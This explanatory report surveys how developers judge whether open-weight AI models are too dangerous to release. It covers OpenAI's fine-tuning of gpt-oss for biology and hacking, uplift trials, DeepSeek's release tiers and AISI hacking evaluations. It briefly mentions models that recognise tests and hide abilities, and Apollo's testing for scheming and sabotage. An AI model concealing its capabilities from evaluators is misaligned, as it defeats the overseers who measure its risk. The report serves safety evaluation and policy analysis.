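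For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to answer specialist questions while searching the web. In early experiments, it was weakest at debugging laboratory procedures, so they had o3, a hosted OpenAI model, insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they used 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text.

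They then compared the result with o3 and with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The retrained model's biology results were:

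| Biology test | Expert score | Against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% | Below | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

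On four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

Hacking ability improved much less. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the retrained model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges. No model completed an attack in any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That may be feasible for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

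OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after this training. OpenAI also judged that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not advance them significantly, and it published the weights.

#### What the reviewers could not check

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations and at least partly addressed all six that METR considered most urgent.

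METR's remaining objection was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "pre-registered" thresholds internally, meaning it had fixed them in advance, but it did not share them. The conclusion that the retrained model was below High depends on two claims, that it was generally no more capable than o3 and that o3 was below High. Outsiders can examine the evidence for the first claim, but they have to rely on OpenAI's judgment for the second.

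The second step was also a close call. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was using, all but the one on errors in published procedures. Whether a model beats the experts also depends on the baseline. On the test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, every model in OpenAI's comparison beat 63%, the threshold for the top fifth of individual experts, but none beat 80%, the score for the experts' most common answers.

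Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might get more from the model than they did. Their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they did not restore the hazardous biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. METR adds that OpenAI's definition of the attacker left out better-resourced groups, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model extensively and published the result. The comparison with the other three open models probably overstates the risk gpt-oss adds, because Wallace and colleagues retrained only gpt-oss and may have underestimated what attackers could already do with the others.

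The results apply to a 2025 model, so they don't show that current open models are safe. gpt-oss mostly failed at hacking because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly, struggling with tools or giving up too early. Newer models are much better at long tasks, so the same retraining today could produce a model that is far more dangerous at hacking. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. Their method is still the most thorough published worst-case fine-tuning test for open weights.

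### Inkling and the comparison with existing models

Thinking Machines Lab used OpenAI's study as a model when it tested Inkling, which it released on 15 July 2026. Its internal tests covered weapons and hacking, general misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Four outside organisations had early access:

- Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules on what the model should do.
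- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognised tests.

The company also ran a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst case.

Its conclusion that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk rests on a comparison with reference models, which are existing models that a developer judges a candidate for release against. DeepSeek also uses them in its release policy. With this comparison, a developer doesn't have to answer the difficult question of how much ability is too much, and the result can be quite convincing when the candidate is clearly behind. Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench, a test of using a computer through typed commands, against 82.7% for GLM-5.2, which was already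 open. Unlike gpt-oss, Inkling can interpret images, which could help someone in a laboratory, but the open model Kimi K2.6 did better on a test of image understanding.

The evidence for the most serious dangers is harder to judge. The fine-tuning seems to have been narrower than OpenAI's, since the model card describes versions with suppressed refusals but mentions no training to improve the model at biology or hacking. The card also gives no scores for those two areas, so readers can't tell how close Inkling came to the reference models. This evidence is probably enough for a model well behind the leading open ones. The developer of a leading model would need a fuller test, because it couldn't argue that a stronger model was already open.

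Developers also have to run the same tests on a reference model, with the same tools and effort. Even then, the comparison shows only what the release adds, so Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

### Do better scores mean more help for a novice?

Uplift trials compare people who have a model with similar people who do not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 people chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters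 that normally block dangerous requests.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, though this difference fell just short of significance.

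The trial could have missed a real effect of the models because so few people finished. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore plausible, but an average benefit much above 2.6 times is unlikely.

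Results from written tests of similar models were very different. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately with AI as with ordinary internet search. The novices' models included o3 and Claude Opus 4, which the laboratory participants could also use.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why strong test scores led to so little success in the laboratory. Experts write the test questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong. Some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so access alone was apparently not the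 limiting factor.

A stronger model could fix the wrong sequences fairly soon. It may not do as much for a novice's unsteady hands, though automated laboratory equipment and better use of images and video could help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer specialised tools make fewer errors and people are getting better at using AI. The trial is good evidence that written tests can overstate how much a model helps novices, but it can't show that a model from late 2026 would help them as little as the tested models did.

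Uplift trials are generally too slow for release schedules. Nearly eight months passed between the start of this trial and the publication of its results, and a developer would rarely wait that long to publish weights. Developers could run shorter trials on the steps where novices usually fail, and save full trials for models that come close to a limit.

### Choosing whose uplift counts

The laboratory participants knew little biology but had a fully equipped laboratory, which is an unusual combination. The result may not apply to a trained biologist without a laboratory. Zhang's threat-actor profiles make such assumptions about the actor explicit. Five of the six attributes are rated on five-level scales, and the other on a four-level scale. Money, for example, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months.

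One of Zhang's two worked examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has access to a university laboratory and has very little money. This person already knows the science, so a test of factual questions would be largely irrelevant. Zhang suggests using participants with expertise to test whether the model helps with planning. The other example is a five-person criminal group with good technical skills and a week to act, but limited knowledge of its target. The test here should measure whether the model speeds up research on the target and makes particular methods of attack easier.

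Current safety policies are often vague about the attackers they have in mind. Zhang examined the twelve AI developers that had published safety policies by April 2026 and found that some described attackers only as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". Three didn't describe the attacker for either weapons or hacking. Magic, a small AI company, was unusually specific and described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Such details affect test results because they determine how many attempts a tester should allow the model and how much computing to use on each.

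The scales allow 12,500 profiles, and the method doesn't identify which ones matter most or estimate how many people fit each one. A developer could still choose profiles that make its model look safe. With open weights, a novice can download a version that an expert team has retrained, so at least one profile should combine a novice's knowledge with the best modified model that anyone is likely to share.

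### A margin for measurement error

Even a well-designed test can miss much of what a model can do. Attackers may find better prompts, tools or training data than the testers did, or spend more. Zhang cites work by AISI in which models completed more hacking tasks when they could generate more text on each attempt, so tests that allowed less text had understated the danger.

Models that recognise tests may also hide some of their ability. Retraining a model to succeed at a task probably recovers some of what it hid, since the training rewards success, but only for the kinds of task the developer thought to include. Published weights can become more useful later. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning, or having a model reason repeatedly about a problem, has already pushed models well beyond their advertised abilities.

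A developer can allow for these errors by setting its release limit below the level it considers dangerous. Suppose a model becomes too dangerous when an attacker can get it to score 50 on a hacking test. The developer's measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. A skilled attacker could get 6 points more than the developer did, and better tools will add another 5 before a stronger open model makes this one irrelevant.

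A model that scores 48 in the developer's test looks safe. But an attacker should eventually be able to get about 59 from it, well above the limit. To keep the chance of clearing a model that is exactly at the limit down to 5%, the developer has to subtract 1.645 × 4 = 6.6 points for random error, as well as the 6 and the 5:

50 − 6.6 − 6 − 5 = 32.4.

Better testing makes the margin smaller:

| What the developer does | Random error | Attacker's advantage | Later improvement | Highest score it can clear |
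|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the model as released | 6.6 | 6 | 5 | 32.4 |
| Runs four times as many trials | 3.3 | 6 | 5 | 35.7 |
| Retrains the model for hacking first | 6.6 | 2 | 5 | 36.4 |
| Does both | 3.3 | 2 | 5 | 39.7 |

Running more trials reduces only the random error. Worst-case fine-tuning reduces the attacker's advantage, here from 6 points to 2, because the developer has already done much of what an attacker would do. Neither reduces the allowance for later improvement, which has to be larger for open weights than for a hosted model.

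The margin can lead a developer to withhold a safe model. With the first method, a model that attackers could never get above 45 would still fail about 65% of the time, and the public would lose its benefits for no gain in safety. The developer therefore has good reason to pay for better tests.

A developer would also have a reason to repeat a test until the model passed. A model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single try, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent tries. The developer should therefore publish the test, the limit and the number of attempts before it sees any results. An outside reviewer could then check the decision, which METR could not do for gpt-oss.

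## Where have developers and researchers drawn the line?

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it will decide whether to release a model's weights. Few developers have written such a policy mainly for downloadable models. The large American companies' frameworks deal mostly with hosted models, and some developers that regularly publish weights have said little about how dangerous a model would have to be before they withheld its weights.

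### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights and that the usual question is "through which channel and on what terms" to release a model. Before any release, it tests the model in four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), a Beijing newspaper report, says the tests must establish, for each area, what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

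The second question matters most for loss of control, which DeepSeek defines as people no longer being able to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, distinguishes a model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to do so from one that deceives them unprompted. For hacking and biology, a published model's inclinations offer less reassurance, because someone who downloads the model can train them away.

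DeepSeek then compares the candidate with the strongest models that anyone can download and the leading closed models offered through an API. The result determines which of three tiers the candidate falls into.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The candidate passes the ordinary safety assessment |
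| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, mitigations, consideration of a phased release, and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented margin of safety, and committee approval |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek has decided not to cross, and a red-line analysis estimates how far a model is from it. For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers mitigations that still work after publication. Every candidate for open release, whatever its tier, must also go through the tests without the filters DeepSeek runs on its servers.

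A model gets a separate tier for each risk area, because one that trails the frontier on average could still lead in one dangerous skill. A model rated L1 for biology and L3 for hacking has to meet the L3 conditions.

According to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), DeepSeek records each harm's severity, likelihood and uncertainty, along with how much the release adds to existing risk and how much it adds cumulatively. Recording the cumulative risk is a sensible response to the problem of small increases adding up. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. The alternatives are to pause the release, substitute a different version of the model, or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

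The committee that approves L2 and L3 releases consists of DeepSeek staff. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that it may invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews adds that the teams evaluating models must be independent of the teams managing releases.

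Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how the tiers would work on a real model. Moonshot cut the release version's hacking skills, and in the results Constantin reported, that version was worse at exploiting software flaws than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which was already open. The version without the cuts was better than V4.1-Flash. Judged on that test alone, the release version would be L1 for hacking and the uncut version would be at least L2. The cuts would have been enough to avoid a red-line analysis only because V4.1-Flash was already open; otherwise the release version might also have been L2.

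### What the policy leaves undefined

DeepSeek gives no numerical limits. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek May Stop Open-Sourcing Its Most Powerful AI Models Over Safety Fears*, reports that the company calls its red lines prudential commitments, which rest on expert judgement and will change as expert opinion does. Relying on judgement is understandable in fields where experts disagree, but it means that two honest committees could reach opposite decisions from the same results.

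The size of the safety margin is also unsettled. Every L3 decision depends on the margin, and 程 calls quantifying it one of the policy's real tests. DeepSeek has to document the margin internally but does not promise to publish the analysis. It does promise that each model card will list the risks it assessed, summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators, and give its reasons for release. Outsiders will therefore see the conclusion and some of the evidence, but perhaps not the analysis that connects them. METR had a similar difficulty with OpenAI's unpublished criteria for High.

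Measurement error can make it hard to tell whether one model "matches" another. Suppose DeepSeek measures both its candidate and the strongest open model with a random error of 4 points. The error in the difference between their scores is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. A candidate that is really 5 points better will then score lower about 19% of the time, and DeepSeek would put it in L1 by mistake. A careful developer would treat any candidate close to the boundary as L2.

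Refusals also make closed models hard to compare against. SaferAI could not finish its hacking test of Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often, and DeepSeek would presumably have the same problem. If DeepSeek counted refusals as failures, it would underestimate the closed models and place more of its own models in L3. That would be cautious, but a model's tier would then depend on a rival's filters. It is also unclear whether a model counts as a reference if its developer offers it only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

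DeepSeek's reported conditions require only tests without its external guardrails, not a worst-case fine-tuning test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Such a test is probably the most useful addition DeepSeek could make, because it would improve measurement in every tier without requiring anyone to agree on a numerical threshold.

### Thinking Machines' two questions

Thinking Machines Lab asks whether a model is safe and whether the ecosystem is ready for it. The first depends on which harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people can get and use it, and what happens when someone removes its guardrails. The second depends on whether organisations can patch their systems early or catch an attack in progress, and whether researchers have developed tools for using AI models to strengthen defences on a large scale. A model that is too risky to publish today could be published once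 defences improve, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

The company also thinks it isn't enough to show that a model adds nothing to the dangerous-capability frontier. For Inkling, it considered whether the model's ability to handle images and sound, its ease of customisation, or its accessibility would make existing harmful capabilities easier to use. DeepSeek's tiers do not capture this well. A model slightly worse at hacking than the strongest open model, but small enough to run on a laptop, would be L1, even though it could make that skill available to many people who can't run a trillion-parameter model.

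The company sets no threshold for either question. It does not say how ready defenders must be or how much evidence is enough, which it also leaves open in its rule for widening access in stages. The two questions cover more than DeepSeek's tiers do, but they are weaker as a limit because it would be hard for an outsider to show that a given release broke the rule.

### Frameworks written mainly for hosted models

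Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, came closer to a plain limit on releasing models. It rated models by how much they would help someone bring about specific catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. Meta rated the risk high if a model would help significantly but not enough to make the attack possible. It would then not release the model, and would restrict access inside the company until mitigations had brought the risk down to moderate. Meta would stop development only if the risk was critical, meaning that the model would uniquely enable the attack. Withholding the weights required only a high rating, which did not depend on the model's help being unique.

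The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had no separate threshold for open weights. OpenAI could release a model that reached High capability only with safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Most of those safeguards run on OpenAI's servers, so High is close to an upper limit for open weights unless researchers find protections that survive publication. OpenAI treated it that way with gpt-oss. The framework also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a High model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI disclosed the change publicly and judged that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. The company's leadership made the final decision, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group.

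Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in 2025, set critical capability levels and recommended a degree of security against weight theft for each. These recommendations also imply a limit on publishing, though only indirectly, because there is no point in guarding weights that anyone can download. Google keeps its Gemini models on its servers and publishes the smaller Gemma models, so it has not had to use the framework to settle a hard case about releasing its best model's weights.

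Nvidia's 2025 framework scored models for risk by their capabilities, intended use and autonomy, and called for more senior review as the score rose. If a model showed frontier capabilities before deployment, Nvidia would initially restrict its weights to essential staff. The framework is much less specific about when that restriction would end.

All four companies based their decisions on a model's capabilities or risk, which makes their levels more stable than DeepSeek's tiers. But they wrote those levels with other safeguards in mind. A company can conclude that a High model is acceptable to host, and its staff may still find little guidance in the same framework on how much lower the limit should be for a model released for download.

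### Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral

The other large open-weight developers have mostly shown their limits through individual releases. Moonshot, for example, aimed not to extend the frontier of hacking ability with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This limit covers only one risk area and is relative to what existing models can do. Moonshot explained it as a choice about that model, so it may not apply to the next one.

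Z.ai has gone further. In the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, it concludes that thresholds should be set at a lower level of capability for open models than for proprietary ones. But co-writing a framework is a weaker commitment than promising to withhold particular models under it, and the delay to GLM-5.3 in August came before the framework. It is still unclear what Z.ai would do if two more weeks of work on the safeguards were not enough.

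Alibaba and Tencent have also recently disclosed measures to curb misuse, according to Faisal, who mentions no threshold at which either company would withhold weights. Mistral, the French developer, signed the voluntary commitments that governments and companies agreed in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to say at what level a model's risks would become intolerable and to publish their policies by a summit in February 2025, but Mistral missed that deadline.

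Chinese developers have drawn these limits without a clear instruction from Beijing. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that the government could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 and did not, so officials evidently considered the risks acceptable. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called to "encourage open source and openness" but also asked for security and controllability. Many people took his call for openness as an endorsement of publishing weights whatever the risk, but Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance openness with security and control.

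He also explains why a strict limit would hurt these companies. Open releases reach users whom a company short of chips could not serve itself, and they bring attention that helps a start-up find investors and staff. A relative limit suits such a company fairly well because it restricts the company only when it is at or near the frontier.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026 US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that Microsoft organised, dated 24 July, responded to pressure of this kind. In the passages Willison quotes, the signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a handful of providers creates single points of failure. They say open weights let a broad community examine a model's behaviour, find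 its weaknesses and develop safeguards.

These are good arguments against a blanket restriction on open weights. They are less useful for deciding whether to release a particular model, because researchers may find its flaws only after attackers have copies.

Dario Amodei replied three days later in a statement from Anthropic. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thought the reported ban would not reach the people who would use a model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, since they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He thought it would mainly protect American AI companies from competition.

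He wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Tests would then determine whether open models pose extra risk and whether developers can reduce it. He adds that the testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

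Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample was biology, where a capable enough model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case.

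That example is strong, and the quoted parts of the letter do not address it. But Amodei's proposal has the same gap as the letter, because he does not say what result should stop a release. A mandatory test needs a pass mark, and since he expects that open weights may pose a higher risk than hosted models, some models would presumably pass as a hosted service but fail as a download. For those models, the test would effectively ban developers from releasing the weights. The signatories have some reason to want to see the pass mark before agreeing to the test, particularly when the proposal comes from a company that sells hosted access.

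### What researchers have proposed

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made an early case for limiting the release of model weights in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They concluded that some future models would probably be too risky to open, at least at first, and that developers should assess the risks before deciding, including what others could do by fine-tuning. They asked how far a developer could achieve the aims of openness, such as outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control over the technology, without releasing the weights. For example, it could give researchers privileged access or let outsiders take part in decisions about the model. They also wanted governments to oversee open models when the stakes were high enough. They did not name a capability threshold, which was reasonable in 2023, when nobody had a model that clearly needed one.

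*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, replaces the choice between open and closed with a series of tiers. How open a model may be depends on a rigorous risk assessment and on the safety its developer has demonstrated. One advantage over DeepSeek's scheme is that a rival's release does not by itself move a model into a less restrictive tier. But the tiers are harder to apply, because nobody has settled what would demonstrate safety, whereas DeepSeek can find out in a few weeks whether its model beats another at hacking.

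Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons in a June 2025 post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had this capability. Greenblatt estimated, very roughly, that open-weight models with this capability would cause 100,000 deaths a year in expectation.

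An expected 100,000 deaths a year could mean a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people, with no such attack in most years. The estimate is a judgement about rare events, and no one has the data to check it. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found that models of that period helped novices little, which is some reason to think those models were below the level Greenblatt had in mind.

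He did not think the case for campaigning against such releases was clear. He weighed the number of deaths against benefits that he thought might plausibly outweigh them, mostly by reducing larger dangers such as AI systems escaping human control. Open weights would let people outside the leading companies do safety research on capable models and give the public a better idea of what AI could do. He was more worried about open weights for much more capable systems, whose release could add to those larger dangers.

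The conclusion is unstable because it depends on a tiny change in the probability of loss of control. If loss of control could kill everyone, about 8 billion people, then lowering its probability by 1 in 80,000 each year would save about 100,000 lives a year in expectation, as many as Greenblatt thought open release would kill. Nobody can measure a change that small, or even tell whether open release raises or lowers the probability. People who accept his estimate of the deaths can therefore disagree about open release because they guess differently about loss of control. This seems a poor basis for a developer to publish a model's weights, because release would cause biological harm fairly directly, while the compensating benefit depends on a long and speculative chain of events.

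### Fixed limits and moving limits

The table compares the published rules and proposals. It leaves out Greenblatt because he considered a level but didn't propose a rule.

| | What it measures | Level for holding back weights | Default | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Ability in four areas, compared with open and closed models | The closed frontier, or any unacceptable risk | Publish at L1, withhold at L3 unless there is a margin | Internal committee for L2 and L3 |
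| Thinking Machines Lab | Risk added to existing open models, and defenders' readiness | None stated | The most open option the evidence supports | The company |
| Meta (2025) | Help towards a catastrophic attack | Significant help | Withhold until mitigations reduce the risk | Company leadership |
| OpenAI (2025) | Dangerous ability, after harmful retraining in the case of gpt-oss | High, unless safeguards suffice | Withhold at High without such safeguards | Company leadership, with internal advice |
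| Google (2025) | Critical capability levels | Implied by the security required | Not specified for weights | Internal governance body |
| Nvidia (2025) | Capabilities, use and autonomy | Frontier capabilities | Restrict weights at first | Senior review within the company |
| Moonshot (one model) | Hacking ability compared with existing models | Extending the frontier | Cut the ability, then publish | The company |
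| Amodei's proposal | Cyber, biological and alignment risk | None stated | Test before release | Not specified |
| Özcan and colleagues | Assessed risk and demonstrated safety | Varies by tier | Closed unless shown safe, for advanced models | Developer, under shared standards |
| Seger and colleagues | Assessed risk, including fine-tuning | None stated | Share in other ways if too risky | Developer, with government oversight |

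An absolute limit, such as Meta's "significant help," stays at a given level of ability or harm until someone decides to change it. A relative limit depends on what other models can do, so it moves whenever a rival releases a more capable model, even if nobody has reconsidered how much danger is acceptable.

Suppose experts agree that a model is too dangerous to publish once it scores 70 on a hacking test, and a developer has a model that scores 75. The developer withholds the weights and reviews the decision every six months.

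| | Strongest open model | Strongest closed model | DeepSeek's tier for the model | Under a fixed limit of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50 | 72 | L3 | Withhold |
| After 6 months | 65 | 85 | L2 | Withhold |
| After 12 months | 80 | 95 | L1 | Withhold |

The model drops from the strictest tier to the most lenient within a year, even though it hasn't changed. A fixed limit can instead be too strict. In the last row, it still withholds a model when anyone can download a better one, which denies the public the benefits while barely hindering attackers.

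A relative limit can also be too strict. If the best closed model scored 30, one that scored 35 would be L3 even though it was far below the dangerous level. DeepSeek's policy avoids this problem because its red lines are meant to be absolute. The tier determines how closely the company must examine a model, but whether it may publish the model depends on how far the model is from the red line. A model that scored 35 would be 35 points below the line, so the company could release it.

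DeepSeek's tiers are weakest at L1, where the reported conditions include no red-line analysis. Omitting that analysis is safe only if the strongest open model is below the red line. In the last row it is above the line, so any developer using DeepSeek's tiers would need only an ordinary assessment to publish models that score between 70 and 80. Each would add little by the usual measure of marginal risk, though some might be smaller, cheaper or easier to adapt than the strongest open model. DeepSeek could close most of this gap by requiring a red-line analysis for L1 models whenever the strongest open model is near or past a red line.

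## How close are open models to the levels at which closed developers added safeguards?

When closed developers' tests suggested that a model might be too dangerous to offer without protection, they added filters or limited who could use it. Comparing open models with those closed models gives a rough idea of how close the open ones are to a dangerous level.

### The levels closed developers flagged

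| Date | Model | Ability that caused concern | How sure the developer was | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Helping people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons | Could not rule it out | Added filters and tighter security |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats ("High") | Had no definitive evidence, acted as a precaution | Added filters and monitoring |
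| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting serious flaws ("High") | Could not rule it out | Added monitoring and kept some uses for vetted customers |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Confident that the ability had leapt | Gave it only to selected organisations |

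Mythos Preview is the only one of these models whose developer claimed it actually had the worrying ability. Matching Claude Opus 4 in biology therefore shows only that an open model has reached the level of a model that might have been dangerous. Developers have still kept their precautions on later models. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology a month after doing the same for ChatGPT agent, and Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4's protections on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

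Outsiders at first disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was such a leap. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and found that the model was a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was less clear. Some of the doubt came from tests of an earlier version of the model, which scored very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both models also scored near the maximum on several older tests, which hid the difference between them.

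OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with filters, so the two companies did not use the same threshold for restricting access. By November, OpenAI also offered a cyber model, Daybreak, to only a limited group.

### AISI's July 2026 study

AISI's study is the most detailed public measurement of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as cryptography or working out how a program functions without its source code. Eighteen tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, and eight normally needed an expert with more than ten years in the field. The rest fell in between. Each model had five attempts per task.

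AISI also ran each model ten times through "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It finished about where Opus 4.5 had, which put it just under seven months behind.

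AISI's headline estimate that open models lag by four to seven months comes from these results. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer figure describes the best open model on each test. V4-Pro did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading hacking model even at release.

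The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. On those that both V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker could buy about 70 attempts at the network with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, though this wouldn't help much if V4-Pro kept getting stuck at the same step.

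AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because it comes from fewer tests. A model may stall because it can't hack past a particular step or because it loses track of a long plan, and the results don't show which. The network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. But on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, far below two closed models from April, GPT-5.5 (40.7%) and Mythos Preview (57.2%).

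### The joint test of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after the hosted model appeared and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026) reported that the weights were live by 30 July. The public therefore had an outside assessment before the release became irreversible, which is unusual.

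Kimi K3 did better on the simulated network than on ExploitBench, where it was far behind the leading US models. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on the network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In AISI's tests that spring, Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22.

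Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, but it shows that a model whose weights were about to become public had the ability. Until then, only four publicly released models had completed the attack, all of them closed.

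The institutes called the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

### Open models since August

| Open model | Weights public | Test | Level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
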